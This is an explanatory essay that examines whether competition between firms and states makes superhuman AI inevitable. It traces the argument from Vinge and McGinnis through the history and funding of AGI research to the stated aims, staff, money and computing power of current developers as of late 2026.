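# Does competition make superhuman AI inevitable, and who is actually working on it?

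## What is claimed when superhuman AI is called inevitable?

Since at least 1993, some writers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) research will eventually produce machines far more capable than any person. They say nobody can prevent this because firms and states compete, and if one stops, a rival will carry on. Others accept that competition speeds up the work but deny that it makes the outcome inevitable. If superhuman AI is inevitable, bans and pauses are wasted effort, and people can influence only who builds it and how carefully. If it isn't, calling it inevitable may do harm by discouraging people from seeking an agreement they could have reached.

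### Strong AI, AGI and superintelligence

Strong AI is the older name for a machine that matches human intelligence in every area. The law professor John McGinnis used it that way in *Accelerating AI* (2010), for machines with "the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving". The philosopher John Searle used the same phrase for a computer that literally has a mind. He argued against that idea with the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for manipulating the characters and gives sensible answers without understanding a word. Whether Searle was right makes little difference here, because a program that planned better than every general staff would worry rival states just as much whether or not it understood anything.

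Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and is used here as a synonym for strong AI. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, in an article that almost nobody noticed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, reintroduced it a few years later when he proposed it as a book title. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, traces this history and sets out four current definitions that differ enough for a system to meet one and fail another. OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, the researcher François Chollet by how efficiently a system learns, DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic by a system's ability to speed up research.

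Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work. Definitions differ on whom it must outperform. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass even the cleverest person. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind sets a higher standard in an essay summarised by *Что будет после AGI* (2026), which says a superintelligence would reliably outdo large groups of specialists at tasks that take people years. Superintelligence also requires breadth as well as a high level of ability. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate.

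On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that makes "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the meaning that federal law already gave to "artificial intelligence", which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards goals people set. A program that suggests films would qualify, so the official term does not imply superhuman ability.

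The newest systems in late November 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An OpenAI researcher said that the new Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains"; the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wants. Inc. Russia reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof had passed independent technical checks, but the Clay Institute, which offers a prize for a solution, had not recognised it. Superintelligence in the full sense remains a forecast, and researchers dispute whether current systems amount to AGI. In September Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg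 Brockman said "I do think we're there"; AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came with the first language models. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects it in 2028 or 2029 and lists continual learning, memory and consistency among the things still missing.

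### Two statements of the claim

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the claim its best-known early form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium that March. He used "Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and older ways of predicting the future fail. He expected it within thirty years and said he'd be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

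In one paragraph of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge argues that if the Singularity can happen, competition will make it happen, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He writes that the economic, military or even artistic advantage of every advance in automation is so compelling that forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

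In this argument, the competitive advantage comes from each advance in automation, not from superintelligence itself, so nobody has to want superintelligence for it to be built. Banks seeking faster trading, armies seeking better targeting and film studios seeking cheaper effects would bring it about between them. Vinge also used competition to argue against the idea of building safety rules into the machine. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestrained machine, so human competition would favour the dangerous one. He didn't think AI was the only route to superhuman intelligence. Computer networks, closer links between people and computers, and biology might each lead to it, so a ban on AI alone would leave other ways open.

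Vinge was less certain than his most famous sentence suggests, and the "if" in it is a real condition. He cited Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued against machine intelligence. He also reported a minority view that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Progress in hardware would then have levelled off in the early 2000s, and no Singularity would have followed. In 2007 he gave a talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which appears in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Even in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the magazine version of his 1993 essay, where he calls the event an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology, he adds that people are free to set the initial conditions,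 which leaves the manner of its arrival partly open.

If all governments forbid a technology, though, the "someone else" would have to be a government that cheats or a group that no government can police, and Vinge describes neither.

McGinnis argued against Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had called for "relinquishment", meaning that humanity should give up the technologies that lead to strong AI. McGinnis argued that if the United States gave up AI alone, rogue states would have more reason to develop it. A global treaty would face the obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament, and worse ones, because inspectors could not verify it. A nuclear bomb needs a large, visible infrastructure and relatively few technologies, whereas many routes lead to strong AI and, in his words, research on it "can be done in a garage", or at least by institutions no richer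 than colleges. Joy had also suggested that scientists swear an oath against dangerous AI research. McGinnis replied that many would refuse, that governments would not let their scientists keep the oath, that private industry would pay people to break it, and that even a willing scientist could not tell in advance which discoveries would advance AI. He added that a country would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents.

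He drew a milder conclusion than Vinge. He called strong AI "quite plausible", provided that thinking does not depend on a particular material, that hardware catches up with the brain (which he expected between 2025 and 2030) and that programmers can write the software. He called it certain that prohibitions would fail, but only under "current technology and current geopolitics". He proposed that the US government fund research on AI that would not harm people, so that it got ahead of other kinds.

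That limit matters because much of the argument about verification depends on the idea that such systems could be built in a garage. If the most capable systems come to need enormous sites full of specialised chips, inspectors will have something to look for. But those needs could also shrink. *Что будет после AGI* puts growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5 times a year and growth in the efficiency of training algorithms at three to six times. Even the lower rates compound to a factor of more than three million in ten years, which is consistent with Genewein's projection that a task needing $1 billion of computation today might need only $1,000 a decade from now. If these trends hold, a level of capability that is easy to police at one date may be much harder to police later.

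### The premises

Put together, the two arguments rest on five premises:

1. Feasibility: people can build superintelligence with means they have or could get.
2. Demand: enough capable actors want it, or want each of the steps that lead to it.
3. Dominance: each of those actors does best to continue, whatever the others do.
4. No exit: no agreement or law can change that.
5. Replacement: if one actor stops anyway, another takes its place.

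Dominance is a strong condition. It holds in the prisoner's dilemma, but it fails if some actors would rather hold back as long as the others did. It also depends on how much a lead is worth. Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich but hardly changed the balance of power, and that all developed countries now have them. On his account, a lead is decisive only if there is a sharp threshold, such as an AI that improves itself so fast that a rival six months behind never catches up. Without such a threshold, a cautious actor loses some profit and then copies the leader. This considerably weakens the case for dominance, but it also poses a problem for critics of inevitability. Electricity and cars spread everywhere without anyone having to win a race, so a technology may be very hard to avoid even when no single actor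 would suffer much by waiting.

The argument includes the replacement premise because people sometimes act against their interest, out of conscience, fear or misjudgement. If dominance held for everyone and everyone acted on it, no one would stop and no one would need replacing. With replacement, the claim can hold even if not everyone is compelled to go on, as long as at least one capable actor is willing to continue at every moment.

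Replacement and no exit also support different versions of the inevitability claim. The modest version is that superintelligence will come whatever any single firm or state decides, and replacement is enough to support it, because others would continue if one abstained. Vinge made the much stronger claim that superintelligence would come even if all governments were afraid of it. Replacement can't support that claim, because if every competitor agreed to stop, none would be left to take over. The stronger version therefore depends on no exit, the premise that no such agreement is possible. People often defend the modest version and then conclude that treaties are pointless, which follows only from the strong one.

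### Sooner, likelier, hard to stop, certain

"Competition makes superhuman AI inevitable" can mean at least four things, and they need different amounts of support.

The easiest claim to defend is that competition makes superhuman AI come sooner. It assumes feasibility, demand, and that rivals put in more effort, or take less care, than a lone developer would. It doesn't require dominance or the failure of treaties. If a single unhurried laboratory would have finished in 2060 and five rivals finish in 2035, competition has brought the date forward by 25 years without changing the outcome.

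That competition makes superintelligence likelier is a claim about whether it ever arrives. Here the number of separate attempts counts. Let *f* be the chance that superintelligence is feasible at all, *p* the chance that any one actor would persist and succeed if it is, and *n* the number of actors. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that somebody gets there is

*f* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

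With *f* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.5 (made-up numbers), the probability is 40 percent with one actor and about 78 percent with five. Adding more rivals raises it towards 80 percent but never above, because they all face the same laws of nature. A treaty that bound everyone would also affect them all at once, so a one-in-four chance of such a treaty would lower the ceiling to 60 percent. This conclusion therefore requires demand and some degree of replacement, but only a chance of feasibility, and it can hold even if there is a real chance that an agreement succeeds.

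The claim that development is hard to stop is about the effort rather than the result. It depends mainly on dominance, or something close to it, and replacement, together with a weakened form of no exit, on which agreements are difficult and burdensome but possible. It does not require feasibility, because rivals could be unable to stop pursuing something that nobody can build. McGinnis comes closest to this position, since he is firm that bans fail but only hopeful about strong AI itself.

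Certainty needs everything. Feasibility has to be a fact and not a good bet, demand has to last, no law or agreement can be allowed to work, and somebody must always stand ready to continue. It also needs a premise that usually goes unspoken, that no war, economic collapse or other disaster cuts the work short. Doubts about the separate premises add up: someone 90 percent sure of each of the five, treating them as independent, should be only about 59 percent sure of all five together. (They aren't really independent, so this is a warning and not an estimate.)

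Predicting that superhuman AI could arrive soon also does not imply that it is certain to arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz saw a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 but acknowledged that laboratories or governments might act together to slow or pause its development.

### Why did so few people try?

If self-interest compels everyone to pursue strong AI, many people should have been pursuing it for a long time, but by most accounts they weren't. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI, told Musser that if you talked in the 1990s about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". Later surveys of AGI projects also described a small field, though it's unclear how reliable their counts are. The lack of interest is even harder to explain if the research was cheap enough to do in a garage, as McGinnis suggests, and the payoff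 was enormous.

Perhaps the incentive was weak while the goal looked remote. A prize worth $1 trillion in thirty years, discounted at 10 percent a year, is worth about $57 billion today, or $57 million to a laboratory with one chance in a thousand of winning it. That is not much for a large company, but it would fund many garage-scale projects. So this explanation works only if the people with money put the odds far lower or saw no advantage in starting early. The step-by-step reading of Vinge helps, because on that reading the money went to nearer advances, and strong AI could come out of them as a by-product. Agüera y Arcas's view of language models gives this some support. He argues that models trained on the narrow task of predicting the next word became general because that task requires so much knowledge of the world. If this account is right, the inevitability claim survives in a conditional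 form, in which competition starts to compel people only once the goal, or a profitable step towards it, looks near.

The other possibility is that the claim overstates the effect of incentives. Researchers also care about what their colleagues will think of them, and funders follow fashion and their own beliefs about what is possible. People don't pursue an advantage they don't believe in. On this account, people ignored a supposedly irresistible advantage for decades for reasons that had little to do with its value, then began pursuing it partly because attitudes had changed. Attitudes can change again, and laws can change too.

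The two accounts agree about the quiet decades but predict different behavior once the goal looks close. If people held back only because the goal was far off, then actors who see it within reach should keep going even when it frightens them, and others should replace any who drop out. If habits, beliefs and rules matter as much as the prize, some actors should be able to stop, and at least some of those who do should not be replaced.

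## Was research on strong AI really small and short of money?

Strong AI was the field's original aim. John McCarthy and his co-authors planned the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They wanted to find out how machines could simulate any feature of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks finds "no lack of ambition" in their proposal. Herbert Simon, who wrote a supplement to it with Allen Newell, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

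Funders lost patience well before the twenty years were up. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain withdrew support for most of the field. US military agencies, which had funded a lot of open-ended research, began asking for definite applications. Funding recovered in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a single job such as configuring computers. Much of that funding ended when the market for them collapsed at the end of the decade.

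Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, attribute the turn away from AGI to technical difficulty, which led most researchers to "narrower, more immediately practical forms of AI". Career pressures probably explain the rest. A researcher working on handwriting recognition could show lower error rates before a grant ended, but there was no agreed test for measuring progress on general intelligence. Researchers left after trying and failing to build strong AI, which is consistent with incentives weakening when a goal looks remote and doesn't suggest that they had never cared about reaching it.

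### What the remaining enthusiasts said about money

Ben Goertzel took his doctorate in mathematics because the AI that computer science departments favoured in the 1980s had little to do with what he privately called "real AI". He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that building a community around the subject had seemed hopeless until about 2002. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who worked on the 2002 book that spread the term AGI, gave a similar account when Morhardt interviewed him for Intel. He said that when he was ready to start building prototypes, he came across "a few other people" who still wanted to make thinking machines.

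In 2005 Goertzel asked Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, to help him raise money for AGI research. Klein failed to raise any from investors and decided that they first had to make the subject respectable. In 2006 they held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, which they paid for out of their own modest savings, mostly Klein's. Goertzel discovered there that many AI researchers hid AGI ambitions, and sometimes AGI projects, for fear of damaging their reputations. A count of people who openly worked on AGI in those years would therefore have missed some of the interest, though probably not much full-time work.

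Goertzel was asking for fairly little money. In a 2010 blog post, *what would it take to move rapidly*, he said the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress on his design was around ten of the right people working full-time on AI development, plus around five great programmers. If each were paid $100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the team would cost $1.5 million a year. A decade later, Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) listed lack of funding and inadequate computers among the main obstacles he saw. He had an obvious interest in saying the field lacked money, and he told Muehlhauser that he had promoted it partly to attract funding for his own projects. But his story about the investors is specific and would be an odd one to invent.

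It is less clear whether a lack of money held the research back. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) describes a questionnaire that Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, and his colleagues gave to 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference. The median participant gave AI a 50 percent chance of passing a Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for human in conversation, by 2040. When Baum's team asked them to imagine $100 billion in funding (a typo made this $1 billion for some of them), their forecasts moved by only a few years. AI Impacts points out that people who attend an AGI conference are likely to be optimists about AGI, so the dates deserve little weight. The small effect of the money is more interesting, because it suggests that the field may not have known how to use $100 billion well, even if a single project badly needed $1.5 million.

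### Estimates for AI as a whole

Early attempts to measure research on strong AI mostly measured AI in general, where there was much more to count. In *How Big is the Field of Artificial Intelligence?*, Sinick (2014) and a co-author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated that AI made up roughly a tenth of computer science. AI accounted for 106 of the 1,360 computer science journals in Microsoft's academic database and about 10 percent of the publications, or 20 percent including neighbouring subjects such as computer vision. Six of the 46 Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science, had gone to AI research. The number of AI publications at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, then grew by about half every five years up to 2010.

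Their funding figure is weaker. The US National Science Foundation had $636 million for computer science in 2011, of which $169 million went to a division with three programmes, one of them close to AI. Sinick and his co-author assumed that each programme got a third, which gives $56 million for the one close to AI. They hadn't yet looked at military agencies, companies or other countries. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk, repeated the $56 million in its *Presentation on AI Risk Status* and added that most funding came from private companies and was hard to tally.

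The MIRI post also includes an example of how these counts can go wrong. Microsoft's database listed 11,338 organisations in computer science and 21,802 in AI and its neighbouring subjects, so part of the discipline appeared to have almost twice as many organisations as the whole. The post calls this a puzzle and gives the figure little weight. None of its numbers separates AGI from the rest of AI, and nobody had a figure for AGI alone.

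### Listing every project

Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to identify every active AGI project. He went through 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists, then added keyword searches and what he already knew. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. The largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain. All six projects based in China were small, although the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum works, noted that some belonged to organisations with the resources to expand them quickly.

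In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the exercise. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and followed up readers' suggestions. A project qualified if it described itself as an AGI project or did research towards something that counts as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. They counted brain simulation as AGI. They considered a project active if it had put out something visible between 2018 and 2020, even a blog post, so one that closed in 2019 stayed on the list. They left out 39 others that advertised an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it.

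The 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries. It also applied its new methods to 2017 and found that Baum's count of 45 should have been at least 70. The table uses the 2020 coding rules throughout.

| | Baum's 2017 list | 2017, recounted | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Wholly or partly in private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Wholly or partly in universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
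| Identifiable military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Small or small-to-medium | 25 | 49 | 53 |
| Large | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Almost all of the apparent growth came from better searching. Of the 39 projects on the 2020 list that Baum hadn't included, 26 turned up only through new search methods. Without those methods, the total would have gone from 45 to 46.

Most projects were tiny. "Small" meant about five full-time staff or fewer, and "large" meant about fifty or more. The largest project had over 100 times as many people as the smallest, some of which were one person's hobby. Taken literally, the size bands imply that the 68 projects below "large" employed between 400 and 1,000 people in total, but this is only a rough guide because funding and publications were also used to rate size. The four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, a Swiss brain simulation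 project started by the Human Brain Project's founder.

The survey gave little support to the idea of a race between states. The United States led 32 projects and China five. Chinese organisations were partners in another four, and Americans took part in six of the nine projects with Chinese involvement. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought this looked more like cooperation than competition. The survey also counted nine projects with military connections, which mostly did basic research, often with grants from US defence agencies. Cyc, a Texan project that had been encoding common sense by hand since 1984, had analysed terrorism for the US military, and a company that grew out of the Soar project at the University of Michigan advertised tactical uses. The researchers identified no major strategic military programme and concluded that "no government is aggressively pursuing AGI for its strategic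 advantage".

That finding applies only to the public record. The survey could not determine whether 61 of the 72 projects had a military connection, and it would have missed any secret programme. It also classified projects by where the work took place, so the Human Brain Project counts as academic even though the European Commission had committed $1 billion to it over ten years from 2013. That was a lot of government money for a listed AGI project, but Europe's stated hopes were for medicine and economic revival, and nobody has suggested that the Commission was trying to reach superintelligence before the United States.

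Fitzgerald and colleagues called their count of 72 projects a lower bound because they used only published material and searched mainly in English. Six of the projects they traced back to 2017 had no public presence that year, and they guessed that about six might be invisible in 2020. They also warned that deciding what counts as AGI involves judgement, and that another researcher could read the same evidence differently.

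### What a list of projects could not show

The authors concluded that little had changed since 2017. They collected most of their data between June and September 2020, after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 at the end of May. GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), over 100 times as many as its 2019 predecessor. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training for each task. The survey's entry on OpenAI covers its funding, partners and attitude to safety, but doesn't mention GPT-3.

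That omission matters because the survey's method could not have registered the change any other way. OpenAI counted as one project out of 72, with the same weight as a hobbyist's spare-time project. The top size band had no upper limit, so a laboratory could grow from 60 people to 600 without leaving it. The survey did not measure computing power, and it used money only as one sign of size among several. "Little had changed" was a fair description of how many projects there were and where they were based, but it gave almost no information about how fast the biggest ones were moving.

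A more serious problem was the treatment of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which produced GPT-3 and its successors. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that did only deep learning unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one and including them all would have produced "the unremarkable finding that there is a lot of active deep learning work". In hindsight, that was the important finding. They classified Google Brain, one of Google's main AI laboratories, as narrow, although its researchers had helped invent the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, in 2017. They found no AGI projects at Alibaba or Amazon, both of which have since built general-purpose language models. Meanwhile, two brain simulations made up half of the "large" category.

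This was understandable in 2020, when many experts thought deep learning could never lead to general intelligence. The authors wrote that if it could, the landscape "would look substantially different". They sorted projects by their stated aims. If Agüera y Arcas is right that general ability came out of next-word prediction, those aims are a poor guide to who is making progress towards it.

### How the money arrived

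Investors started to take AGI seriously several years before the surveys. In 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg suggested on his blog that someone set up "a kind of AGI VC company" to back several promising teams and drop those that failed, according to the LessWrong post *2009 shane legg funding safe agi*. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Future of Life Institute put the price at over $400 million and Fitzgerald and colleagues at $650 million; either would have paid for Goertzel's fifteen people for more than 250 years. By then DeepMind had combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, in a single method that learned to play seven different Atari games, though this wasn't general intelligence. The purchase gave DeepMind an owner that could afford to wait for a return. DeepMind's published accounts for 2019 show a loss of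 about £477 million.

OpenAI's founders were reacting partly to Google. In a 2015 email that later came out in litigation, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. This is the replacement premise, and it helped to create a new competitor. OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges that December, but by its own account in 2024, the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Even the best-known new AGI laboratory had much less money in its first few years than its publicity suggested. In 2019 it created a company that could offer investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, explicitly to develop AGI.

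The results on scaling then gave investors something definite to pay for. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss *L*, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. As they increased the training compute *C* (the amount of calculation used in training) and divided it well between a bigger model and more data, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

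*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of roughly 11 percent. That's a small gain for so much compute, but the pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could estimate in advance how much better a larger model would predict text. Researchers can't tell from the curve which abilities will appear as the loss falls, and it doesn't guarantee general intelligence. GPT-3 made scaling look more promising, because a model trained only to predict text could also do many other things.

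When people at the 2009 conference imagined $100 billion in funding, they had no such curve to show what it could buy, which may be why it barely changed their forecasts. After 2020 a large budget had an obvious use, and rivals followed quickly. By April 2022, DeepMind, Google, and Microsoft with Nvidia had each announced a language model larger than GPT-3. The release of ChatGPT that November attracted public interest and much more capital.

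Almost everyone openly pursuing strong AI was therefore "small and under-resourced" until about 2013. That stopped being true of DeepMind in 2014 and of OpenAI in 2019. It still described most of the 72 projects in 2020, but by then the typical project was a bad guide to the field, and by the end of 2022 it clearly didn't describe the leading developers. The timing fits the conditional form of the inevitability claim, in which competition drives development only when the goal looks near. It fits less well with Vinge's picture of terrified governments, since companies led the way and, as far as the public record shows, no state was running a serious AGI programme when the decisive results came in. The money also followed a change in what a few people believed was possible. Legg and Altman were acting on such beliefs years before anyone had a scaling curve to show investors, so we can't use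 the history up to 2022 to separate the effect of the expected rewards from the influence of the people who first took them seriously.

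## Which companies are trying to build superhuman AI now, and with what resources?

Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November 2026 by selling shares to the public and to a few large companies. It was the biggest stock-market debut so far, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The total is slightly more than the sum Baum's team asked people at the 2009 AGI conference to imagine.

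### What the developers say they are building

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it would try to build AGI directly, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In a 2024 essay he described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at once, which is close to superintelligence. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reported that the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares set out an ambition to build systems that could reshape the world economy. After reading the whole prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that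 the core plan is "closing the loop", or using each version of Claude to build a better one. On his reading, Anthropic also presents the dominance premise to investors as a business risk, claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Google DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence". In February 2025, the New York Times reported a memo in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs that June and a month later published a letter about "personal superintelligence", an assistant that helps each person with their own goals. He contrasted this with rivals' plans to automate all valuable work.

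Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the true nature of the universe", and said at its launch that the company would do this by building a good AGI. It is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, and is called SpaceXAI. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024, and they announced that safe superintelligence would be its only product.

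The most detailed Chinese statement came from Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud-computing company. At its cloud conference in September 2025, he called AGI a certainty and only a starting point. He described three stages leading to "artificial superintelligence". AI first learns to reason in general from the written record of human knowledge. Then it uses tools and acts in the world to assist people, which he thought was already happening. Finally, it gathers its own data from the physical world and improves itself until it surpasses people. In the same speech, he said Alibaba would add to the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already planned to spend over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it would benefit from the future Wu predicts, but he also committed the company's money to that forecast.

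Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund. He told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that his problem was getting advanced chips, not money. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University and now trades as Z.ai, also describe AGI as their goal. So does the research team at ByteDance, the company better known for TikTok. These are the firms' own statements, and the Chinese government's aims may differ.

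Some companies train very large models but say that superhuman AI isn't their goal. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told the New York Times in 2024 that he didn't believe in AGI and compared talk about it to talk of creating God. Nvidia trains models, but its main business is selling the chips that other developers need. Saudi Aramco, an oil company, trained a very large model for industrial use. Microsoft is harder to classify because its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025 but said he wanted systems with limited autonomy that kept serving people, in fields such as medicine.

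### Staff, money and machines

To compare these companies' computing power, Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, converts their chips into "H100 equivalents". One unit is the processing power of an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers and counts all the chips, owned or rented, that they use for research, training and serving customers.

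The OpenAI estimate is the firmest, because OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of its data centres. This was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that the company's computing power grew roughly 17-fold in those two years, faster than its power supply, because newer chips do more work per watt. For Google DeepMind, Epoch had to guess what share of Google's chips the laboratory uses. Its estimate ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, which is wide enough that DeepMind may have had more computing power than OpenAI.

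Staff numbers are even harder to compare between companies. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the company filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The later figure is at least five times the combined staff of the 68 smaller projects in the 2020 survey, roughly estimated from their size bands. But Anthropic's total includes people in sales, law and accounts. Epoch AI warns that such totals don't compare well with Google's, because support workers at Google may not belong to its AI division and some AI researchers may work outside it. Companies also differ in how much work they send to contractors, and increasingly in how much they give to AI. Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that since April 2026 Anthropic's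 own use of Claude, at list prices, has been worth more than its monthly staff costs excluding shares.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in spring 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*. By November it was reportedly seeking more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as The Paypers noted in *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

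The last column of the table gives single sites where possible, because chips are easier to link in one place than across several. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so these entries go out of date quickly. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Developer | Stated aim | Staff | Research spending or funds raised | Compute in use, Dec 2025 (H100 equivalents, Epoch AI) | Largest known cluster |
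|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI, then superintelligence | – | $122bn raised, spring 2026 (SaaStr) | 1,743,000 | – |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | 5,300, Sept 2026 (IBTimes UK); research staff – | $107bn raised, Nov 2026 (WGCU) | 1,190,000 | New Carlisle, Indiana: about 700,000, Sept 2026 (Epoch AI) |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | – | – | 1,583,000 | – |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" | – | – | 996,000 | Prometheus, June 2026 (Cottier); size – |
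| xAI | AGI | – | – | 615,000 | Colossus 1 and 2 together: about 550,000, Dec 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Superintelligence | – | $3bn raised by Nov 2025 (Sutskever) | – | – |
| DeepSeek | AGI | – | – | – | 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, Dec 2024 (DeepSeek's V3 report) |
| Alibaba | Superintelligence | – | 380bn yuan over three years, Feb 2025, all cloud and AI infrastructure (Alibaba) | – | – |
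| Moonshot | AGI | – | – | – | – |
| Zhipu | AGI | – | – | – | – |

Anthropic's row is the fullest partly because US law makes a company disclose a lot before it sells shares to the public. Google and Meta publish accounts for the whole business, with little detail on any one laboratory. The Chinese developers probably have far less AI revenue to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But Alibaba and ByteDance can also pay for research out of their other businesses, so AI revenue doesn't strictly limit their spending.

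### How many have trained the largest models?

Another way to measure concentration is to count who has actually trained a very large model. For an ordinary language model, the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP) is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and *D* is the number of pieces of text, or tokens, in its training. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That puts it above 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

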